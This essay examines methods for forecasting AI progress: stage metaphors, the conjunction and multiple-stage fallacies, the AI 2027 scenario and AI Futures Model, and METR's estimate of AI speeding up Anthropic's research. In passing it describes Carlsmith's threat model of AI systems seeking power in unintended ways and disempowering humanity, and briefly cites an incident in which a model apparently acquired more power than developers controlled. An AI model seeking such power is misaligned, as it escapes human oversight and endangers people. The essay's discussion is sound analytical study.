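In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used a different metaphor of growth in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei thinks humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", and he hopes it will reach adulthood. His metaphor treats human civilisation as the growing child, as many of the theories Nisbet studied did.

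According to Amodei, the passage is inevitable, but we may not reach adulthood. He thinks powerful AI could lead to catastrophe, but that we have good odds of avoiding it if people act carefully. His essay therefore describes history as leading towards an end without claiming that we are bound to reach it.

Amodei's reasons for expecting powerful AI soon don't depend on the comparison to adolescence. He points out that models have improved predictably for a decade as developers trained them with more computing power, and that some of the best engineers he knows now leave almost all their coding to AI. AI also writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next models. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously. These reasons don't support the word "inevitable", and he says the trend isn't certain to continue.

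Adolescence ends, so Amodei's metaphor may lead readers to assume that the dangers of AI will pass with time. Parents can expect a difficult teenager to grow up because they have seen others do so, but we have only one humanity to observe, like the single caterpillar in Popper's example. Some of the risks Amodei lists, such as a dictator using AI to seize power, could last as long as powerful AI exists. His case for optimism doesn't need the metaphor, because it depends on what people do.

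### Is AGI a milestone?

Many forecasts use artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their endpoint, or as the last stage before it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI is no use for either purpose. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a clear goal for the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use changed the world at once. They expect that AGI will be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects, for five main reasons.

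Narayanan and Kapoor argue first that nobody will know when AGI has arrived. Some definitions refer to AI's effects on the world, which also depend on people. An AI can't replace medical researchers, for example, if people won't let it experiment on patients. Other definitions refer to how the AI works inside, which is hard to observe, or to its test scores, which can be high even if the AI isn't useful. They conclude that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect. In Danto's terms, "the first AGI came out in 2025" would be a narrative sentence. This is a good objection to using AGI as a checkable milestone, but a vague boundary can still matter, as the one between day and night does for drivers, who need headlights after dark.

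Their second premise is that new technology takes decades to spread. Electricity, computers and the internet all did, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. This is strong evidence against a sudden change across the whole economy, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research almost immediately.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They think a lead of a few months matters little if countries take decades to put AI to use. But if AI could greatly speed up its own development, a small lead might grow before rivals caught up, so their argument depends partly on how fast AI research can advance.

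The fourth premise separates capability from power. An AI's capability is the range of tasks it can do, while its power depends on what people let it do. According to the paper, Amodei's definition of powerful AI combines the two by including both proving theorems and directing experiments. The distinction is useful because people could build a very capable AI and still restrict it, though they may not always succeed. The incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026 suggests that developers don't fully control how much power their models have.

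Finally, they doubt that superintelligence would soon follow AGI. AI was already doing a significant part of AI research in 2025, but computing power, the need to collect real-world data, or researchers crowding around popular ideas could still limit progress. They concede that they could be wrong about this. If AI could keep improving itself, some effects might be sudden even if the technology took decades to spread, and they want early warning systems for this. They add that AI could reach AGI while still far from such self-improvement, or vice versa.

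That concession gives their critics the most important point. If AI takes over AI research and makes progress several times faster, governments will need to know, whether or not anyone calls that AI AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still reject AGI as a milestone, since they object that definitions of AGI don't identify this event. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the bottlenecks would limit research once AI was doing it.

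Some of the remaining dispute may be about words. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI that chief executives could consult on most or all of their big decisions. The post argues that such an AI would be AGI or very close to it.

### A test for stages

Three questions help to show whether a forecaster has defined a stage by its endpoint:

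1. Could someone recognise the stage without knowing how the story ends?
2. Does the stage lead to a prediction of its own, beyond the claim that the end is now closer?
3. Would someone who expected a different end group the same events differently?

For a stage to support a forecast, the answers to the three questions should be yes, yes and no. If the third answer is yes, the forecaster can't treat her way of dividing the past as evidence for the end she expects. That doesn't make the stage false, since historians with different interests will always divide the past in different ways. Kohlberg's stage 6 would do badly on the second question, because he kept it as an endpoint although no participant in his long study had reached it.

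A prediction can satisfy the second question and still be wrong. Many early AI researchers thought that a machine able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence, and that its principles would work for other problems. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the winning program's skill at chess didn't turn into general intelligence. Because the researchers had predicted what would follow from mastering chess, events could prove them wrong.

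Technological adolescence fails the test. A doctor can recognise an adolescent by comparing her with other people, but to call a civilisation adolescent we would need to know roughly how long it will last. The 2020s would be part of humanity's old age if it died out in 2100, but more like its infancy if it survived for another million years. The metaphor suggests that a civilisation that survives will reach maturity next, which is true by definition if surviving counts as maturity.

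The Automated Coder does much better. People inside a company could recognise it, and it comes with a prediction about how much research will speed up. A forecaster who expects AI to level off at the ability of a good human researcher and one who expects superintelligence would agree on the day it was reached. But if the second forecaster called it "the second-to-last step before superintelligence", that description would fail the first question, because nobody could know whether it was true until superintelligence arrived.

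## The probability of a chain of stages

A forecaster who has defined her stages well still has to estimate how likely AI is to pass through all of them. A detailed story can make a long chain of stages seem more likely than it is, while multiplying many cautious estimates can make it seem less likely than it is.

### Multiplying the stages

To find the probability that several things all happen, we take the probability of the first, multiply it by the probability of the second if the first has happened, then by the probability of the third if the first two have happened, and so on. This is the chain rule. For three stages, with "|" meaning "given that":

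P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose a forecaster gives each of five stages an 80% chance, given that AI has passed the ones before it. The chance that AI passes all five is:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

AI could be likely to pass each stage it reaches and still be unlikely to pass all of them. If each of five stages has an 80% chance once AI reaches it, the chance of passing all five is 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33. At 95% per stage, it is 0.95^5 ≈ 0.77. Sensible people could easily disagree about whether a stage deserves 80% or 95%, and that difference, applied to every stage, more than doubles the final probability.

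The figure of 0.33 also assumes that AI has to pass every stage. Suppose that when AI fails at one particular stage, it finds a way around it half the time. It then gets past that stage with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the total becomes:

0.8^4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.37

A single detour makes little difference. If every stage had one, though, the total would be 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59.

It is easy to forget that each stage's probability should be estimated given that AI has passed the earlier stages. Imagine a forecaster considering a sequence of five stages. She thinks there is an 80% chance that current AI methods have plenty of room to improve, in which case AI has a 95% chance of passing each stage it reaches. If the methods are instead near their limit, the chance is only 20% per stage. Her probability for the first stage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. But if AI passes it, the methods probably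 do have room to improve, so her probability for the second stage should rise to 0.91. For the remaining stages it should be 0.94, 0.95 and 0.95. Multiplying all five probabilities gives 0.62. If she had used 0.8 for every stage, she would have got 0.33, about half the right answer.

### Why detail persuades

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. The students had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

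The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. To make that reading less likely, the researchers asked another 119 students to rate how likely each statement was, and 82% still rated the longer statement higher. When the shorter statement included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the share fell to 57%. The wording may therefore explain some of the mistakes, but not most of them.

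Professional forecasters gave similar answers about world events. In July 1982 the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students made the same mistake about disasters. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to a California earthquake causing such a flood.

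Tversky and Kahneman thought that a plausible cause misleads people because they find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are together. A break in relations would have been quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and thinking of this raised people's estimates. In the same way, "AI will automate coding, which will speed up research so much that AI automates research by 2030" can sound more likely than "AI will automate research by 2030". The longer forecast includes an explanation of how it could happen, but it is less likely because AI could also automate research by 2030 in other ways.

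The Istanbul result doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and those who saw the short one may not have thought of Poland. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the longer question reminded people of a real danger. A good scenario can be a reason to raise the probability of its outcome, but the outcome must then be at least as probable as the scenario.

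### The multiple stage fallacy

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about both mistakes. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he invited readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a later Facebook post, he criticised people who use this warning to make almost anything look improbable by breaking an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying.

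His main example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. The Alignment Forum's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* lists Silver's six stages, which ran from "free-for-all" to "endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, so his chance of passing them all was at most:

0.5^6 ≈ 0.016, or about 2%

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets implied about 74%. He went on to win the nomination.

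According to Yudkowsky, people who reason like this tend to make three mistakes:

- they don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded;
- they overlook other routes to the same outcome; and
- they avoid very high probabilities, so adding stages pushes the total towards zero.

Slightly underestimating the probability of each step can make the total much too low. If an event has a 90% chance of happening and a forecaster divides it into ten steps, each step needs a probability of about 99% to give the right total. A forecaster who thinks 99% sounds overconfident and uses 95% instead will get a total of about 60%. Using 90% per step gives about 35%.

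Silver's 2% may still have been reasonable in August 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. His figures for the last two stages are harder to defend, because they were supposed to apply to a candidate who had already won several early contests and so had shown he was much stronger than most people thought.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use this method goes too far. His other example was a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had looked for other routes but found none worth including. He admitted that his first version had so many catch-all categories that the chance of failing for "other" reasons came to 75%. But he thought that dividing a large, uncertain question into steps usually helps. Businesses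 do this when they estimate how many people will become customers, and he thought it worked much better than guessing the total.

A forecaster of superintelligence, however, can't measure each step on many people the way a business can. For her, the main benefit of the method is that others can see which step they disagree with.

Listing more routes can also lead to error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite of Yudkowsky's problem, in which overestimating the probability of each route makes the total too high. If a forecaster lists ten independent routes to superintelligence and gives each a modest 10%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%. If each route really has a 2% chance, the total is about 18%.

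### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered AI systems that can make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

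| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
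| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise is about how hard a problem is rather than whether an event happens, so the argument isn't purely a sequence of stages, but the arithmetic is the same.

Carlsmith avoided the conjunction fallacy, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of them. He was also suspicious of his own story because it felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong.

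He handled Yudkowsky's first two points fairly well. His probabilities are conditional, and he raised the one for the fourth premise because, if the second and third are true, developers are probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. He also acknowledged other routes, for example that somebody might build such a system out of curiosity even without strong incentives. He therefore called his total a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

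Yudkowsky's third point is more of a worry, because five of Carlsmith's six probabilities lie between 40% and 80%. In May 2022 he announced that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, but modest changes to the premises would be enough to produce it. If the first five were 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, the result would be:

0.74 × 0.91 × 0.46 × 0.74 × 0.46 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

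All of these are within 11 percentage points of his original figure. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His method shows where the uncertainty is but doesn't reduce it much.

To check whether the number of premises had affected the answer, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three, which again gave about 5% (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2). This is only slightly reassuring, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He also pointed out that using fewer premises has its own risk, because a single premise can hide several conditions that must all hold.

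In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued that Carlsmith's framing may bias people towards low estimates because it focuses on avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If lasting safety requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of safety is only 33%. Whichever outcome a forecaster divides into many steps will tend to look unlikely. Carlsmith also wrote versions of his argument in positive terms, but they only reverse the same premises, so they don't answer this objection. Forecasters can check for this bias by estimating the same risk both ways and investigating any large difference.

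### Adding up the time

People who forecast dates often add up the typical length of each stage. This can give the wrong date even if every length is right.

Suppose that three stages each have a median length of one year, so each is as likely to take more than a year as less. Suppose also that their lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the natural logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1. Each stage then has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 0.37 and 2.7 years. A stage can take many years longer than the median, but it can't be shorter by a full year.

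If the lengths are perfectly correlated, all three stages take the same time, so the total is three times the length of one stage. The median total is therefore exactly three years.

If the lengths are independent, there is no simple formula for the median of the total, but the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation gets close. It treats the total as another lognormal distribution with the correct mean and variance:

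mean of one stage = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 years

variance of one stage = (e − 1) × e ≈ 4.67

mean of the total = 3 × 1.65 ≈ 4.95 years

variance of the total = 3 × 4.67 ≈ 14.0

median of the total = 4.95 ÷ √(1 + 14.0 ÷ 4.95²) ≈ 3.9 years

With three independent stages, the median total time is almost a year longer than if the stages were perfectly correlated. There is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one stage takes longer than its median, and a long delay in one can easily outweigh the time saved in the others. Perfect correlation would lower that chance to 1 in 2, because all three stages would finish early or late together.

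Correlation also makes extreme totals more likely. Three perfectly correlated stages have an 80% chance of taking between 10 months and 11 years in total, compared with roughly two to nine years for independent ones. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will expect the last stage somewhat too late and underestimate the chance that it comes very soon.

The lengths of AI stages are probably partly correlated. In an August 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland said he considered the time until AI automates coding "quite correlated" with the time from then to superintelligence. If automating coding takes little extra computing power and few new ideas, the later milestones may not need much more. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the stage lengths, the median total in the example would be about 3.5 years.

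Readers can make the reverse mistake by subtracting one median date from another to get the time between them. Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was 2032, and his median for AI that beats top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks was 2035, but his median for the time between the two was about 1.25 years. A forecaster should therefore publish the length of each stage as well as the dates, and say how strongly she thinks the lengths are correlated.

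### The case for detailed scenarios

Every added detail makes a scenario less likely, but Lifland thinks one as detailed as *AI 2027* is still worth writing, partly because its writers learn from writing it.

Writing out the stages in detail helps expose hidden assumptions. *AI 2027* has an ending in which the leading company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe. The team also tried to write a version that would still end well if making AI safe took much longer. Lifland recalled that they couldn't come up with anything realistic, because it required geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe. Someone who had just written "the companies slow down until AI is safe" might never have noticed the problem. The team's failure shows what others would have to explain if they predicted such a future, though it doesn't prove that future is impossible.

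A detailed scenario also contains claims that others can check or dispute. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argued that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

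Even choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month it probably won't, so a writer who always picks the likeliest event will leave it out every time. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is:

1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 52%

A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, although any particular surprise is unlikely to happen.

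Detailed scenarios are also hard to revise, because changing one part of the story means changing everything that follows from it. By the time *AI 2027* came out, its writers had begun to think several companies might be close together, but they kept a single clear leader because rewriting the story would have been too much work. Many readers also focused on the year 2027, which Lifland attributed partly to the title. These problems are good reasons to publish probabilities for the main claims alongside the story, so readers don't have to guess how confident the writers are.

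### How to write a forecast that can fail

Tversky and Kahneman found that people reason better about combined events when they count cases. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second answer should never be higher, but it was for 65% of the students. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% of students made the mistake. The figure fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

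Forecasters can do the same with possible futures. The invented forecast below covers coding and judgement (choosing experiments), two of the milestones from the earlier count of possible orders. Either could come first.

| What happens by the end of 2031 | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Coding, then judgement | 36 |
| Coding only | 24 |
| Judgement, then coding | 3 |
| Judgement only | 5 |
| Neither | 32 |

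The table contains the conditional probabilities. Coding comes first in 60 futures, and judgement follows by the deadline in 36 of them, so the forecaster gives judgement a 60% chance of following in time if coding comes first. Someone who agrees with her about coding but not about what follows can see that they differ on the 60%.

It also includes the other routes. AI reaches the judgement milestone in 36 + 3 + 5 = 44 of the futures. If she had considered only the route through coding, she would have said 36%.

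The forecaster has also stated what would violate her expected order and how likely she thinks that is. Judgement comes first in 8 futures, whether or not coding follows. If this happens, it will count against her compared with a rival who gave it a 40% chance, but it won't prove her wrong, since she gave it 8%. A forecaster who claims that the order is fixed has to put a zero in both rows where judgement comes first, so a single company that reaches judgement first will refute that claim.

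## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model as tests

The AI Futures Project has published enough numbers, and graded itself often enough, for readers to check its forecasts in detail. Outsiders have also begun to measure whether AI that helps with AI research makes AI improve faster, which is the link those forecasts depend on most.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which helps build the next. The early agents save engineers a few hours or days. A later one is a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, defines this as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The scenario moves from the superhuman coder to superintelligence within 2027.

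The AI Futures Project later clarified that 2027 was its most likely year, not its median. The two can differ because delays can be very long. For example, if a forecast put 25% on 2027, 20% on 2028, 15% on 2029 and 40% on later years, 2027 would be the most likely year but the median would fall in 2029. A co-author wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's first-named author, had already moved his own median to 2028 before publication, and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Its authors therefore expected events to run somewhat slower than the story.

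### Three stages, one set of formulas

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 turned the story into equations. Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when this will happen, the first version of the model used METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, meaning how long people need for the hardest coding tasks that AI can do. It extended the trend until the horizon was long enough, in the authors' judgement, for AI to replace the engineers. In the model, shortages of chips or money slow the trend, and help from AI itself speeds it up.

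Once coding is automated, a company can set up experiments faster, but it still needs research taste to choose good ones and learn from them. The second stage automates that taste. It goes quickly if the company has plenty of computing power for experiments and if AI's taste is already good when coding is automated. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

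In the third stage, AI gets better at finding ideas while good ideas get harder to find. If AI's improvement wins, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Then any number of doublings will fit into:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the one before, successive doublings take 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months and so on, and progress fizzles out unless the company gets more computing power. Both outcomes occurred in the simulations. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model's estimated chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, the last stage, within a year was only 26%.

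The share of coding that AI can do rises gradually, and the model uses the same formulas before and after the Automated Coder milestone. The threshold for superintelligence is also a choice. The model sets it where AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Setting it at three times would change the date given for superintelligence without changing the underlying curve.

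The stages are therefore labels on a continuous model, so the objection that real progress has no sharp boundaries doesn't apply to it. But the continuity also implies that AI should already speed up research before coding is fully automated, and the size of that early speedup has turned out to be the model's weak point.

### The argument over the first timeline model

The original AI 2027 scenario used a simpler timeline model, and critics focused on the shape of its curve for the growth of AI's time horizon. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The table shows the effect of that assumption if the first doubling takes four and a half months and coding is automated once AI can do tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours).

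| Time horizon at the start | Doublings at a steady speed | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

On the accelerating curve, AI that can barely do anything is less than a year behind AI that can work for 15 minutes. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever level of ability it starts from. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape, and measurements of today's AI hardly affect it.

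The team chose this shape because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually shoot upwards. That doesn't show when the trend starts to bend or how sharply. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about this and that the disagreement can lead to vastly different dates.

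The team's reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, defended using such models to make decisions. It compared them to wargames, which armies learn from even though they can't predict exactly how a war will go. It also advised choosing plans that would work under many timelines, including short ones. This is a sensible defence of acting under uncertainty, but it would apply equally well to a model with a different curve. The team also released a revised model that addressed some of the objections, though the critic thought most still stood.

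A second method started from AI's scores on research tasks and added time for the gaps between those tests and real work. The forum post *comments on ai 2027* objected that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so new gaps appear once AI has closed the listed ones. A reply argued that earlier tests had fallen more obviously short of real coding work, but conceded that researchers had once made this mistake about chess.

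FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times longer to arrive than its co-authors expected. About six months after publication, it checked whether companies were investing in AI to speed up their own research, as the scenario required. Only Anthropic clearly was, while the others prioritized consumer products. This was a good kind of test because it examined a condition of the forecast long before the outcome was due. The largest reported speed-up later appeared at Anthropic too.

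The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

### Scoring the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. They estimated the pace of progress for each numerical prediction, and the aggregate was about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on track.

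The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. One critic noted that, by the team's own estimate, the boost that AI gave to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

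The authors then converted the average into dates. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before its takeoff begins and about 33 months before it ends. At 65% of the pace, these become:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

Because they also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the takeoff back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

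By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%. The August range isn't directly comparable with the February figure because the team had dropped some older predictions from the calculation. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the large miss on SWE-bench no longer counted.

Meanwhile the authors' median dates for the Automated Coder, which had moved later in December, moved earlier twice.

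| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Part of the April change came from METR's updated data, which showed time horizons growing faster and led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Another part came from his judgement of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

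In August the team added two more ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be, because the same few people chose the inputs to each method. The team acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

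### A slower clock can hide a wrong order

In August, the AI Futures Project set out Kokotajlo's four-step method for learning from the scenario. A forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and then speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match. This is a reasonable way to improve a predicted date if the sequence is right. But the method is seriously flawed as a test of the sequence, because the forecaster responds to every miss by adjusting the speed, even when the sequence itself is wrong.

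Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will automate coding after 10 months and the choice of experiments after 20. In fact it automates the choice of experiments after 10 months and coding after 20. Coding arrived at half the predicted pace and the choice of experiments at twice the predicted pace, so the average is:

(0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25

She appears to be slightly too cautious about speed, although she got the order backwards.

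The third step could catch this, because it includes asking whether events are going in "a different direction entirely". But the team hasn't specified what would count as a different direction, so a sympathetic grader can treat almost any surprise as a delay. Scoring order separately would remove the problem. The grader could list the pairs of events whose order the scenario fixes and count how many happened in that order.

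Rescaling also assumes that everything in the scenario speeds up or slows down by the same factor. In February, the boost to research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario, but nine months later it appeared to be ahead. Multiplying the old dates by a constant could not have predicted that change.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

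METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

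Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the explanation (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

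Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated the finding into the terms of their model. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In the scenario, AI speeds up research by this much five months later. The AI Futures Model also gave a low chance of such a speed-up by November, less than 4% even with Kokotajlo's August settings, which produced the most aggressive of the three authors' forecasts.

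All the forecasters in the update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

The size of the surprise depends on which of METR's figures is right. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure for all developers, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A forecaster who trusts the figure for all developers would therefore have much less reason to change her dates.

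### Is the mechanism real?

The model's central claim is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If so, doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger change in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, and she uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in methods is only the square root of the speed-up in labour. Researchers would then have to work:

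2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times as fast

Cotra thinks the current figure may need to be around ten, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That fits an informal poll in which Anthropic staff reported working about 12 times as fast with the latest internal model.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds such numbers implausible. His calculations imply that making every researcher *s* times as fast is as useful as having *s*² times as many researchers, because people in a larger team duplicate work and wait for each other. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them (48 out of every 49) to losing its best AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree.

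OpenAI has put a similar question to its own researchers. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, this implies a speed-up of:

1 ÷ √0.6 ≈ 1.3

According to Tadepalli, that would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. The survey probably understates the total effect of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers. The survey also comes from a different company. Still, a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than an emoji poll.

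Tadepalli's other explanation is computing power for experiments, which METR didn't rule out. If that computing power had grown twice as fast as usual, it alone could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. Adding the effect he infers from OpenAI's survey gives roughly 1.35, close to METR's figure for all developers but well short of 1.9. However, part of the extra computing power may itself be a result of AI's help, because a company whose researchers get more done has a good reason to give them more of it for experiments.

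AI therefore very likely speeds up AI research to some extent, but the public evidence can't settle the dispute over how much. METR saw evidence that Tadepalli didn't, so its estimate deserves more weight than the public figures alone would support, though METR was very uncertain about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

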